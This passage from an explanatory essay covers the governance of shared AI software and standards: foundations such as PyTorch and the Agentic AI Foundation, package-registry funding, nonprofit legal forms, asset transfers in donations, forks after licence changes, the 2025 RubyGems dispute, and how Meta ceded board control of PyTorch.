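# Open-source stewardship and the governance of shared technical commons in AI

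## Shared AI software and standards, and the organisations that look after them

Competing AI companies build their products on much of the same software. They train models with the same libraries, store them in the same file formats and connect them to other programs through the same protocols, all of which are free for anyone to use. Technical commons are software, standards, data formats and models that are open to everyone and that many parties depend on. A technical commons usually has a steward, the organisation responsible for keeping it available, maintained and fairly run. In AI the steward is often a foundation, a nonprofit that holds a project's name and money and sets its governance rules.

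An AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, may rely on four such commons at once. Its model runs on PyTorch, a library for training and running neural networks, and the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are stored in the safetensors file format. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the US nonprofit Linux Foundation, looks after both. When the agent needs more code, it installs packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software run by a charity, the Python Software Foundation. It reaches databases, calendars and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside programs. MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation.

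PyPI has served Python programmers since 2003. The other three each started with a single company that later gave them up. Meta created PyTorch with outside researchers in 2016 and handed it over six years later. In *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), Meta promised to continue investing in PyTorch and to keep it as the main framework for its own research and products.

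Hugging Face, a company that runs a large site for sharing models, created the safetensors file format. Older model files used a Python format called pickle, which could contain code that ran on the user's computer when the file was loaded. A safetensors file contains a description of up to 100 megabytes, followed by the raw numbers, so loading it runs no code from the file. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and is responsible for the project's governance, while two Hugging Face maintainers still lead the daily work.

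Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 and donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation thirteen months later. By then, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that make a tool or data source available to a model. A company that builds on a competitor's protocol risks the competitor changing it to suit itself. Amazon Web Services, a founding member of the foundation, pointed to this kind of worry when it said that a vendor-neutral home would let developers invest in MCP with confidence. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

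These four are a small part of the shared stack. The PyTorch Foundation hosts six projects: PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray, Helion and Safetensors (Simpson, 2026, *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*). According to a press release carried by AIwire (2025), developers build models in PyTorch, vLLM runs the finished models (inference), and Ray spreads the computing over many machines. DeepSpeed makes it cheaper to train very large models. Helion is a tool for writing kernels, the small routines that do the arithmetic on AI chips, and It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors* credits it to Meta. The Agentic AI Foundation started with three projects: MCP; goose, an agent framework from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's convention for a text file that gives coding agents guidance about a particular project.

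More than 100 "ecosystem" projects work with PyTorch, but the PyTorch Foundation does not govern them. The projects it hosts transfer their assets to the Linux Foundation and adopt open governance. Some stewards are companies. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, supports npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, and the software company Sonatype supports Maven Central, which does the same job for Java.

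### The right to use and the power to decide

Copyright law by default gives authors the exclusive right to copy and change what they write. An open-source licence gives anyone standing permission to use, study, change and share the code for any purpose, including commercial ones. Some licences require people who distribute a changed version to release it on the same terms. Others, including the Apache Software Foundation's, let companies include the code in closed-source products.

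An open-source licence does not settle who decides what goes into the next official version of the software. That power is a control right, separate from the right to use the software. Maintainers exercise it day to day by accepting or refusing changes to a project. At the Apache Software Foundation, formed in 1999 around a widely used web server, volunteers who have earned the trust of their peers become "committers" and can alter the code directly. A project management committee drawn from the committers can reverse their changes and must vote on every formal release.

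Users who dislike the maintainers' decisions can fork the project, which means copying the code and developing it separately, under new management and usually a new name. The licence permits this, and the possibility somewhat limits how far maintainers can go against users' wishes. But a fork needs its own maintainers and servers, and it achieves little if users stay with the original.

Forking is even harder with an open standard, a published specification that anyone may implement. MCP is one, and the safetensors file layout is in effect another. A standard is useful because everyone follows the same version. If there were two incompatible versions of MCP, each tool would work with only some agents, so companies that depend on a standard have more reason to fight over the official version than to fork it.

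Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Matt White, calling the safetensors file format a de facto standard for distributing them. Publishing weights gives people less than publishing source code does, because a developer can withhold the training data and training code, and can attach licence terms that rule out certain uses.

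### Why free riding matters when the code never runs out

A million companies can copy PyTorch without degrading the original, whereas a pasture or a fishery wears out if too many people use it. But the attention of the people who maintain the code, the money that pays them, and the capacity of the servers that deliver it can all run out. This scarcity is easiest to see in package registries, which are public stores of code such as PyPI. *Open Infrastructure is Not Free*, a note on the Linux news site LWN, uses the word "commons" for these registries.

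PyPI (2026) reports that its package registry handles more than six billion requests a day, or about thirteen billion including file downloads. Fastly, a content delivery company, answers nearly 99% of them from copies on its own machines and donates this service. Amazon Web Services hosts most of the remaining infrastructure and covers nearly all of that bill with credits. One and a half full-time employees handle new features, security reports and routine maintenance, and one more answers support requests. The Python Software Foundation's spending on Amazon's services had barely changed in eight years, but it was 69% higher in July 2026 than in July 2025. The foundation's director of engineering attributes part of the rise to AI agents and automated build systems, which install packages far more often than a person would.

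Free riding is the use of a shared resource without contributing to its upkeep. In September 2025 eight organisations that run or fund registries and other open-source infrastructure signed an open letter, published on the Eclipse Foundation's site as *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They wrote that a small number of organisations absorb most of the cost, while the great majority of large commercial users pay nothing. The signatories were asking for money and published no breakdown of who pays what, so the letter is better evidence of how stewards see the problem than of its exact size. The growth in demand is better documented. In a follow-up, OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), the registries expected to serve more than 10 trillion downloads that year, and PyPI alone was gaining nearly 900 new packages a day.

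Much free riding is harmless. A company that uses a library without contributing to it places almost no burden on the maintainers, and some users send them bug reports and corrections. Free riding does harm when each extra use draws on something scarce, such as a download server, or when every user waits for another to pay for a repair they all need. Large companies sometimes pay for such work. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) says it could not sustain the machines that test each change to PyTorch without help from members and partners, and names Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. This support keeps the tests running but leaves the project dependent on a few companies with products to sell.

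### Four legal forms

A steward's legal form determines whom it has to serve, where its money can go and who can take it to court. In the United States, nonprofits are formed under state law. To be exempt from federal income tax, they must meet separate federal conditions (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The labels 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(6) refer to the paragraphs of the tax code that contain those conditions.

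| Legal form | Whom it must serve | Can it pay out profits? | Who can enforce its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity, such as the Apache and Python foundations | The public, through a charitable, educational or similar purpose | No | The state attorney general; the federal tax agency, by ending the exemption |
| 501(c)(6) trade association, such as the Linux Foundation | The common interests of a line of business | No, though it may refund members' dues | Its directors and members, under state law; the federal tax agency, by ending the exemption |
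| Public benefit corporation | Its shareholders, the people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit | Yes | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Ordinary company | The company and its shareholders | Yes | Shareholders, who can defend their own interests but usually have no public purpose to enforce |

Both nonprofit forms come with a nondistribution constraint, the legal rule that a nonprofit may not pay its surplus to those who control it. It may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it must put whatever is left into its work. People who donate servers or code can rarely check how their gifts are used, and the rule gives them one less reason to fear that they are making someone else rich.

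Tax rules on who may benefit from an organisation's earnings are worded nearly the same for charities and trade associations. *Exemption requirements*, a page from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, says that none of the net earnings of a business league, the tax code's term for a trade association, may benefit a private shareholder or individual. An IRS guide for auditors adds that an association may refund part of its members' dues. State law often lets a nonprofit that exists for its members' benefit divide its remaining assets among them when it closes, but the Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) give members no claim on the foundation's property and require that, if it dissolves, whatever remains go to organisations that will further its purposes.

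Charities and trade associations differ in whom they answer to. The Apache Software Foundation admits only individuals as members, regardless of their employer, and the members elect a board of nine every year. It never pays anyone to write code, though companies that use the software pay many contributors to do so. The Python Software Foundation spends part of its money on the wider community. It gave $952,000 in grants to 174 groups in 2024, according to its *Donation for the PSF*.

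The Linux Foundation's members are mostly companies, and those that pay larger subscriptions have more influence. Each company in the top tier, Platinum, appoints one director, who must be an employee, officer or director of that company, up to a total of twenty. Gold members, the next tier, share three seats. The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after software for running data centres, is also a 501(c)(6) association. Tax law allows such an association to serve business, provided that it serves a whole line of business. The IRS's *Business Leagues* contrasts this with performing particular services for individual persons. The agency applied the distinction in *Determination Letter 202052025* (2020), which withdrew the exemption of an association of distributors who all had contracts with the same company, because the association promoted two brands rather than an industry.

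Charities can lose their tax-exempt status too. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202448014* (2024) revoked one organisation's exemption because too much of its earnings had gone to a private individual. The organisation then had to pay tax, and its donors could no longer deduct their gifts. Revocation does not recover the money or replace the people in charge, but the state attorney general can ask a court to do both. Ordinary donors and users generally cannot sue, so protecting a charity's purpose depends on a public official being willing to spend time on it.

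A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over a failure to strike that balance. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. An ordinary company that runs a registry has even more freedom, and can start charging for the service or close it, subject to its contracts. Code it has already released under an open-source licence stays free for others to use.

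The nondistribution constraint, which bars nonprofits from paying profits to the people who control them, is a real difference between nonprofits and companies, but it covers only one way of profiting from control. A chip maker with a seat on a foundation's board can benefit without a dividend if the shared software runs best on its chips. The constraint also doesn't prevent neglect. A nonprofit can obey it fully and still leave one overworked engineer to maintain a service used by millions. What stops whoever controls a shared resource from neglecting it or turning it to private use?

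## Who owns the code, the name and the servers

The assets that make up a software project can have different owners. Programmers or their employers own the code. A company may own the name. Someone holds the passwords to the repository, the website and the servers, and someone pays to run them. When a company donates a project to a foundation, only some of these assets change hands, and the code usually stays with its existing owners.

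### What a donation transfers

Under the arrangement described in the Linux Foundation's *Community Project*, contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to the project. Meta therefore still owns the copyright in the parts of PyTorch that its employees wrote. The software's licence also stays the same, and the Linux Foundation's *The PyTorch Foundation Charter* (2025) bars the governing board from changing it or the terms on which people contribute code.

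The trademark does move to the foundation. Its owner decides who may call a product PyTorch, and must by law police that use or risk losing the exclusive right. A company that donated its code but kept the name would have to go on deciding how its competitors could use the name. In *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects*, Dolan (2023), a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, gives this as the reason the foundation has required ownership of its projects' trademarks for over a decade. The Linux Foundation's *Form of Trademark Assignment* (2022) also has the donor authorise the foundation's executive director to sign papers on its behalf, so that the foundation can finish transferring trademarks, accounts and domain names without further help from the donor.

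The registration of a project's domain name, which establishes who owns the name, has to move to the Linux Foundation's registrar, but the settings that direct visitors to particular servers can stay with whoever manages them now. Repository accounts, such as a project's GitHub organisation, also move to the foundation. Whoever has the highest level of access to such an account can add and remove maintainers.

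A package registry entry is easy to overlook. PyPI lists PyTorch as "torch", and anyone with upload rights to that entry can publish the version that users will receive the next time they install it. The registry grants those rights to particular accounts, so a new steward has to make sure that the right people hold them and that former employees of the donor do not. Hosting usually stays where it is. The Linux Foundation leaves projects responsible for running their own websites and services unless both sides agree otherwise.

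| Asset | When a company donates the project | When someone forks the project |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Stays with the contributors or their employers | Stays with them; the fork relies on the licence |
| Licence | Normally stays the same | Comes with the copied code |
| Trademark | Moves to the foundation | Stays behind; the fork needs a new name |
| Domain name | Registration moves | Stays behind |
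| Repository account | Moves | Stays behind, though the code and its history can be copied |
| Package-registry entry | Upload rights pass to people the new steward accepts | Stays behind; the fork needs a new entry |
| Hosting | Stays with the project unless agreed otherwise | The fork has to set up its own |

### A fund for the money and a company for the project

The Linux Foundation keeps a project's money apart from the project itself. Under its charter, the PyTorch Foundation is a fund that raises and spends money for PyTorch and related projects. The software project is a separate entity named "PyTorch a Series of LF Projects, LLC". The Linux Foundation's *The Yocto Project Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement* uses the same arrangement for Yocto, a set of tools for building Linux systems for small devices, and describes LF Projects as a Delaware series limited liability company.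 Such a company can divide itself into compartments, each with its own assets and debts. If it keeps proper records, someone who wins a claim against one project generally cannot collect from another project's assets.

Companies that join the PyTorch Foundation pay into its fund and get a say in its budget. They do not buy a share of the software project, and a company that leaves does not take the name or the repository with it. Trademarks belong to LF Projects or to the Linux Foundation itself.

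This puts a good deal of trust in the parent organisation, the Linux Foundation. It holds the fund's money and has the final say over how it is spent, and any change to the charter needs its approval. It charges 9% of the first $1 million the fund receives each year and 6% of the rest, so a fund that took in $3 million would pay $210,000. It has no duty to do anything for PyTorch that the fund cannot pay for.

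### Who can change the licence

A contributor licence agreement (CLA) is a contract in which a contributor gives the body running a project certain rights over the contribution. If that body is a company, the agreement often allows it to release the contribution on any terms it likes, including closed ones, while everyone else gets only the rights in the public licence. The company can then change the licence on future versions without asking contributors.

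Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a sign-off line to each change instead of signing a CLA. The line, known as a Developer Certificate of Origin sign-off, certifies that they have the right to submit the change under the project's licence. A very large number of people and companies now own pieces of the kernel, and its licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so on the same terms. Moving the kernel to a restrictive licence would mean getting the consent of all those owners or rewriting their code, which Dolan calls impracticable.

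Most Linux Foundation projects use the same sign-off, and a smaller number have contributors sign a CLA with the foundation. Dolan argues that in both cases all contributors would have to agree to a change of licence. That claim is too strong for projects with permissive licences, which allow closed versions. PyTorch has a permissive licence, so a company could put its code into a restricted product without asking anyone, as long as it kept the copyright notices. It could not call the result PyTorch or publish it from the official repository. For such projects, the foundation's ownership of the name and the accounts protects users more than copyright spread among contributors does. So does the foundation's tax-exempt purpose, which makes it hard for it to favour one company. Dolan wrote in October 2023 that no project in a community-focused foundation had ever switched to a restrictive licence.

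### Why companies give projects away

Companies that donate AI software give up a lot of control over it, and they often describe the gift as "democratising" AI. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied what they hoped to get in return. He examined 43 AI software projects donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022: PyTorch and 42 projects at its LF AI & Data Foundation. He collected 40 of the donors' pitch presentations and 37 blog posts announcing donations. He also sent maintainers a questionnaire, received responses from 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

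Osborne sorted the motives into social, economic and technological, and separated individual developers' motives from their companies'. All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was important. Wider adoption mattered to 88%, the foundation's support services to 87%, open governance to 81% and the company's reputation to 75%, while 63% wanted to influence industry standards. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a percentage by about six points.

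In the interviews, a maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool that began at Uber, said he donated it so that it would survive a reorganisation and his own departure. He also said that engineers elsewhere avoid contributing to a project that a possible competitor controls. Kedro came from a consultancy, and its maintainers had clients who worried about what would happen to the software if the team disappeared. Donating it also let the maintainers use chat tools that their employer restricted. Among respondents, 38% said the decision to donate came from developers and 44% said it came from managers.

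Several maintainers thought that Meta had donated PyTorch to defeat TensorFlow, Google's rival library. One called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow". None of them worked on PyTorch, and nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire, so their view of Meta's motives is informed speculation.

Osborne uses four meanings of "democratising AI" from earlier research: making it easier to use, making it easier to develop, sharing the profits and sharing the power to decide. These projects were already open source, so donating them did little directly to make AI easier to use or develop, and nothing to share the profits. It did change who could make decisions, which companies wanted mainly because it might bring them outside help, lower costs and a stronger position in the market. Even that change can be small. A maintainer of Elyra, a tool for building machine-learning workflows, said the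 original inventors still drove every donated project he had seen. Osborne worked as a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, though a British public research council funded the study. His interviewees had some reason to speak well of the foundation, which makes their frankness about self-interest more convincing.

### When the owner changes the terms

A company that keeps the name and the relicensing rights can later move its software from an open-source licence to a more restrictive one. Dolan lists ten companies that did so between 2018 and 2023, including the database makers MongoDB and Elastic. Many complained that large cloud companies were selling their software as a hosted service and keeping the revenue. Licences that require people to share their changes often do not help, because the requirement applies when someone distributes the software, and a company that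 runs it on its own servers is not distributing it. LWN, reporting a talk by the lawyer Richard Fontana, calls this a loophole that "kind of breaks open-source licensing".

On August 10, 2023, HashiCorp moved new versions of Terraform, its best-known product, to the Business Source License, which restricts use in production. Terraform lets engineers describe the servers and networks they need in text files and then creates them. The company could change the license because contributors had signed a contributor license agreement (CLA). HashiCorp's version of the license allowed most production use but not products that competed with its own. The change therefore mainly affected companies such as Spacelift, env0 and Scalr, which sold services built on Terraform.

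Those companies forked Terraform from the last code under the old licence, which nobody could withdraw, and promised to pay engineers to work on it. HashiCorp's own Terraform developers mostly stayed where they were, so the fork needed a new team. It also needed a new name, first OpenTF and then OpenTofu when it joined the Linux Foundation that September, and users had to type "tofu" instead of "terraform". Having the code did not let the fork use HashiCorp's public registry of add-ons, which HashiCorp limited to use with Terraform, so OpenTofu built its own. Many of the add-ons were still open source, and Dolan credits HashiCorp with leaving certain libraries and components under the old licence, which made the job easier.

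OpenTofu published its first stable version in January 2024. That April, HashiCorp accused it of copying code from a newer, restricted version of Terraform, which OpenTofu denied. The fork had attracted users by then. GitLab, a company that hosts code, replaced the Terraform templates in its product with an OpenTofu version. But Terraform survived under its new licence, and IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025.

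The fork of Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for fast access, put more pressure on the company that owns it. In March 2024 the company announced that new versions would no longer carry the permissive BSD licence. Users would have to choose between two licences that restricted selling Redis as a service. The company could do this without special rights from outside contributors because the BSD licence already let anyone build a closed product from the code.

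Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last BSD version, with backing from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer who had been one of Redis's core maintainers, helped start it, and other experienced contributors came with her. Valkey needed a new name, but it could keep Redis's code and the way other programs communicated with it, so most applications needed little or no change. By October 2024 both Amazon and Google were offering Valkey as a hosted service, and Fedora, a version of Linux, replaced Redis with it.

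Redis returned to open source in May 2025 by adding the AGPL as a third licence option. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the source code, which closes the gap that Fontana described. Valkey kept the BSD licence, which lets anyone, including Redis, use its code. Valkey cannot use Redis's AGPL code and keep its own permissive terms.

Companies that depended on the software backed both forks and could pay engineers straight away. Valkey's backers also ran the cloud services through which many customers used Redis, so they could move those customers to Valkey without persuading each one to install it. A scattered group of volunteers would have had the same legal right to fork, but their version would have been much less likely to be widely adopted.

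### What a fork cannot copy

Some assets work only because everyone looks for them in the same place. A fork can copy every package in a registry, but existing software is set to fetch updates from the original address, and authors publish new versions there. Signing keys pose a similar problem, because users' computers check that each release was signed with the project's secret key before installing it. A fork can create its own key, but those computers will reject its updates until their owners choose to trust the new key.

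In 2025 a dispute over such assets broke out in the community around the programming language Ruby. Ruby programmers use two open-source tools, RubyGems and Bundler, to install packages, called gems, from a registry at rubygems.org. Ruby Central, a charity, had helped pay for the registry since its early days. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, a nonprofit founded by Bundler's lead maintainer, André Arko, and began paying for part of the maintainers' work. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found that Ruby Central had a reasonable claim to run the registry, but that the merger agreement did not give it control of the two tools.

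By the summer of 2025 Ruby Central was short of money, and a sponsor had withdrawn $250,000. Arko had resigned from an advisory role, though he still did paid on-call work. He and Samuel Giddins, the charity's security engineer, were building a tool, rv, which could one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central wanted to end both men's access to the live registry, but found it couldn't do so by itself.

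The developer Richard Schneeman explains the reason in the *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (schneems, 2026), which he wrote for Ruby Central after joining its open-source committee that October. The tools and the registry's software shared one GitHub organisation. Members of certain GitHub teams could install new code on the live registry or use its administration panel, where they could change who owned a package. Ruby Central's director of open source had no administrator rights there, and nobody had written down how to remove a departing worker. The charity paid for the servers, but several of the maintainers it wanted to remove controlled access to them.

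At Ruby Central's request, another maintainer, Hiroshi Shibata, made its director an administrator on September 10 and reduced the rights of Arko, Giddins and Martin Emde. The three got their access back six days later, and Emde meanwhile proposed written rules for governing the projects. On September 18 Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko and Giddins from the registry and suspend their right to change the code. The director then removed four people from the GitHub organisation altogether, including Bundler's most active contributor. According to schneems, the director did not know that the command would go so far. By the following week six maintainers had been shut out or had left in protest, including Ellen Dash, who called it a "hostile takeover".

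People still disagree about the motive. Ruby Central pointed to the risk of attacks through the registry. It also cited Arko's offer to do on-call work for free in exchange for the registry's access logs, which contain personal data. Arko said he wanted only information about companies. Critics suspected pressure from Shopify, an e-commerce company that sponsored the charity. A board member wrote publicly about a deadline tied to funding, but Ruby Central denied that any sponsor had made money conditional on the removals. The security argument was weakened when Arko found, about two weeks later, that he could still get into the registry's account at Amazon Web Services. Ruby Central's board has since accepted that it did not consult the maintainers as it should have. It described a security audit as inconclusive because important logs no longer existed.

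The maintainers thought Ruby Central should fork the code instead. The day before the board's decision, some of them suggested that it copy the repositories it needed, and Arko later told Brockmeier that the "Fork" button "has been there the whole time". A fork would have given Ruby Central a copy to control but left the official version with the maintainers. In October 2025 the repositories for RubyGems and Bundler went to the team that develops the Ruby language, led by its creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto. Three of the removed maintainers said that nobody had consulted them. Ruby Central kept ownership of rubygems.org and a share in managing the tools. *Ruby Core Team Assumes Stewardship of RubyGems and Bundler* (Gooding, 2025) reports that the former maintainers offered to transfer all their rights to Matsumoto to end the dispute.

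The name Bundler remained in dispute. Arko registered it as a trademark. Slashdot's *Bundler's Lead Maintainer Asserts Trademark in Ongoing Struggle with Ruby Central* reported that he stressed this did not affect the contributors' copyright. In July, Arko (2026) wrote in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* that the two sides had still not settled. By his count, Ruby Central had lost nine of its ten open-source contributors and five of its seven directors. He is a party to the dispute, and his list does not show how many would have left anyway.

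The removed maintainers built a rival registry, gem.coop. It copies every gem from rubygems.org as it appears, and programmers can switch to it by changing one line in a project's settings. Authors can also publish there directly, under names that begin with their account name. But gem.coop still depends on rubygems.org for the established names, since rubygems.org controls who may publish the next version of each gem. heise's *Final Word* expected rubygems.org to remain the main source of packages.

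Work on the tools has continued, and Shibata (2026), in *What's New in RubyGems/Bundler 4.1*, describes a November release that can keep publishing credentials out of plain text files and skip package versions that are only a few days old. Users kept their software throughout the dispute but had no direct say in who ran the registry. Ruby Central's directors choose their own successors, so the community could not vote them out. Copying the code also gave the community no control over the address everyone installs from.

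### When an AI lab buys the toolmaker

Companies own some widely used open-source tools outright, and AI labs have begun to buy those companies. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, whose software for running JavaScript it used in its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Astral, which makes three tools for Python programmers: uv installs packages, Ruff checks code for mistakes and formats it, and ty checks that the parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data. Astral said the three were downloaded hundreds of millions of times a month in total. Its staff were to join the team that builds Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

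OpenAI wants Codex to run tools, check results and maintain software over time as well as write code, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires Astral to bring Python's most popular dev tools*. Programmers already use Astral's tools for much of that work, which is also why some people worry about OpenAI's purchase of Astral. The developer Simon Willison called the tools "increasingly load-bearing" for Python in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (2026). Makers of rival coding agents that use the tools must now rely on a competitor to fix faults and accept changes. OpenAI could give Codex's needs priority, or lose interest and move the engineers elsewhere. It promised in its announcement to keep supporting the tools as open source, but that does not bind it the way transferring the trademark and repositories to a foundation would.

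There is a reasonable case for being less worried. Astral was never a neutral steward. Its venture capital investors, including Accel and Andreessen Horowitz, would eventually have wanted a return, and a company looking for revenue can change its software's licence, as HashiCorp did. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a discussion on the Python developers' forum, one participant pointed out that many important volunteer projects are "one burned-out maintainer away from shutting down". They compared Astral's work to Meta's spending on improvements to Python itself, which was useful while it lasted and no cause for anger when it ended. In this view, uv has already changed how people think about installing Python packages, and that change would last even if uv did not.

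Astral's tools are also easier to replace than a registry. Their licences are permissive, and uv fetches packages from PyPI, which the Python Software Foundation still runs. If OpenAI neglected uv or restricted new versions, competitors could continue development from the last open release, as Amazon and Google did with Redis. They would need a new name and PyPI entry, and would have to persuade programmers to switch, but they already employ people who could maintain the code.

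## Who decides: company members, maintainers and the PyTorch Foundation

The PyTorch Foundation divides control of its software between the companies that pay for membership and the programmers who maintain the code. The companies act through a governing board, which controls the money, the brand and the admission of new projects, while maintainers decide what goes into each project. The February 2025 version of the Linux Foundation's charter for the PyTorch Foundation sets out this division and the formula by which Meta gave up control of the board over three years.

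### The governing board and its limits

Under the 2025 charter, each Premier member (a company in the top membership tier) appoints one person to the board. General members, the tier below, get one seat for every ten companies, up to three. They can nominate candidates, but the existing board chooses among them. The board can also give a seat to a representative of the nonprofit members. The remaining seat belongs to the chair of the foundation's technical advisory council.

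The board approves the budget, elects the foundation's officers and sets its policies, which also need the Linux Foundation's approval. It looks after the brand and supports legal action to protect the trademarks. A project gains a vote on the technical advisory council only if the project's own technical leaders, two-thirds of the council and the board all agree. When Meta announced the foundation in 2022, it promised that a diverse board would make decisions "in a transparent and open manner". Under the charter, though, board meetings are private unless a majority votes to open them.

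The charter keeps the board out of the "technical management" of PyTorch and the other projects. The board may not change licences or contributor agreements, or set the rules for contributing code or for promoting and removing maintainers. For example, Amazon's representative can vote on how much to spend on test machines, but the board cannot make maintainers accept a change that Amazon wants.

The one large exception is that the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree. On a board with eleven votes, removal needs nine, so any three members can block it. The companies can therefore remove a lead maintainer who favours one of them, but a few rivals cannot do so on their own.

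PyTorch's technical governance rules describe a hierarchy. Contributors report problems and propose changes. Module maintainers each look after part of the code, and core maintainers oversee them and set the project's direction. The lead core maintainer is the "catch-all decision maker".

The technical advisory council has no authority over these people. It coordinates work that affects several projects, develops an overall technical vision and recommends which technical work the board should fund. Each Premier member appoints one voting member to the council, as does each project that has joined it. The PyTorch Foundation's *2025 Priorities for the PyTorch Technical Advisory Council (TAC)* (2025) describes the council as a bridge between industry, the community and PyTorch's core developers. Anyone can attend the council's monthly meeting.

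### How Meta gave up its majority

After Meta handed over PyTorch, the charter reduced its voting power in stages. It first tied Meta's votes to the number held by the other members. If they had 10 votes in total, Meta would have had 1.2 times as many in the year from September 14, 2022, or 12 of 22, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. From September 2024 it would have had 0.8 times as many, or 8 of 18. Meta would have lost its majority but could still have blocked changes to the charter, which require two-thirds of the votes, or 12 in this example. Since September 2025 Meta has had one vote, which would be 1 of 11.

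| Period | Meta's votes | Could Meta pass an ordinary decision alone? | Could it block a charter amendment alone? | Could it block the lead maintainer's removal alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to September 2023 | 12 of 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | No special rule | | | |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 8 of 18 | No | Yes | Yes |
| From September 2025 | 1 of 11 | No | No | No |

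The formula set Meta's votes as a multiple of the other members' total, so new members could not dilute Meta's share while the formula applied. That share was about 55% in the first period and 44% in the later one. Even in the first year, Meta could not change the charter alone to keep its majority, because a change required 15 of the 22 votes and the Linux Foundation's approval.

The charter sets no special rule for the year from September 2023 to September 2024. On a literal reading, its general rule of one vote per member would have applied, and Meta would have dropped from 12 votes to one before rising to eight. The gap seems more likely to be a drafting mistake. The example also leaves out the technical advisory council's representative, whom the formula does not count, but giving that person a vote would not change any of the answers in the table.

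A newer version of the charter, dated January 1, 2026, appears in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*. It drops the formula and gives every company representative one vote, but keeps the four-fifths rule and the ban on technical management by the board.

### Three projects that single companies ran

Meta controlled PyTorch outright until September 2022. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) compares PyTorch up to that point with two other AI projects that each belonged to one company, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting trained models. The researchers identified which companies had written each project's code and which had edited the same files, and interviewed ten contributors who worked for other companies.

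Each project's owner made most of its commits, or recorded changes to the code: Meta made 84% of PyTorch's, Google 85% of TensorFlow's, and Hugging Face 91% of Transformers'. Commits are a rough measure of work, though, and Google wrote only 34% of TensorFlow's lines of code. Many outside companies worked on the same files as one another in PyTorch and TensorFlow, while nearly all collaboration in Transformers involved Hugging Face.

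Some of the collaboration was private. One interviewee, who had worked on PyTorch for a company that sold graphics processors (GPUs), said their team's first goal was to make PyTorch run well on the company's own chips. The team met privately with Meta's developers every two weeks, partly to discuss its unreleased products. The interviewee also described competition between AMD and NVIDIA. If a fault in AMD's code delayed their work, they would ask Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's part of the project. Outsiders found it hard to contribute to features that depended on information they could not see.

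Companies that contributed to these projects also risked the owner changing the licence terms. Hugging Face had moved text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, to a restrictive licence without consulting contributors. A handful of companies forked it. An interviewee whose start-up was one of them said it had also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's other projects, and that the licence change "would never have happened at a foundation project".

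The researchers emailed 350 people but interviewed only ten, and only two of those had worked on Transformers. They point out that a foundation does not necessarily end one company's dominance. Earlier studies they cite found that IBM still dominated projects at the Eclipse Foundation long after setting it up. In OpenStack, the data-centre software that the OpenInfra Foundation looks after, 10% of the companies made 80% of the commits.

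### What the move did to contributions

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, studied how contributions changed after Meta handed over control of PyTorch. PyTorch was open source before and after, so the move changed who controlled it but not who could use it, which makes it a rare chance to measure the effect of control alone.

Yue and Nagle collected the commits to PyTorch's repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. The commits came from 4,138 people, about a third of them at Meta. They identified contributors' employers from email addresses, online profiles and some manual checking. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies probably knew of the plan before Meta announced it. They then compared each group with contributors who had no known company affiliation, such as academics and people using private email addresses. Subtracting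 the change in this comparison group should remove the effect of any general boom in AI that made everyone more active.

The table gives the share of each group that made at least one commit in an average month, calculated from the study's regression results. The shares are low because each month's total includes everyone who contributed at any point.

| Contributors' employer | Before (April 2020 to March 2022) | Transition (April to September 2022) | After (October 2022 to September 2023) |
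|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| All outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
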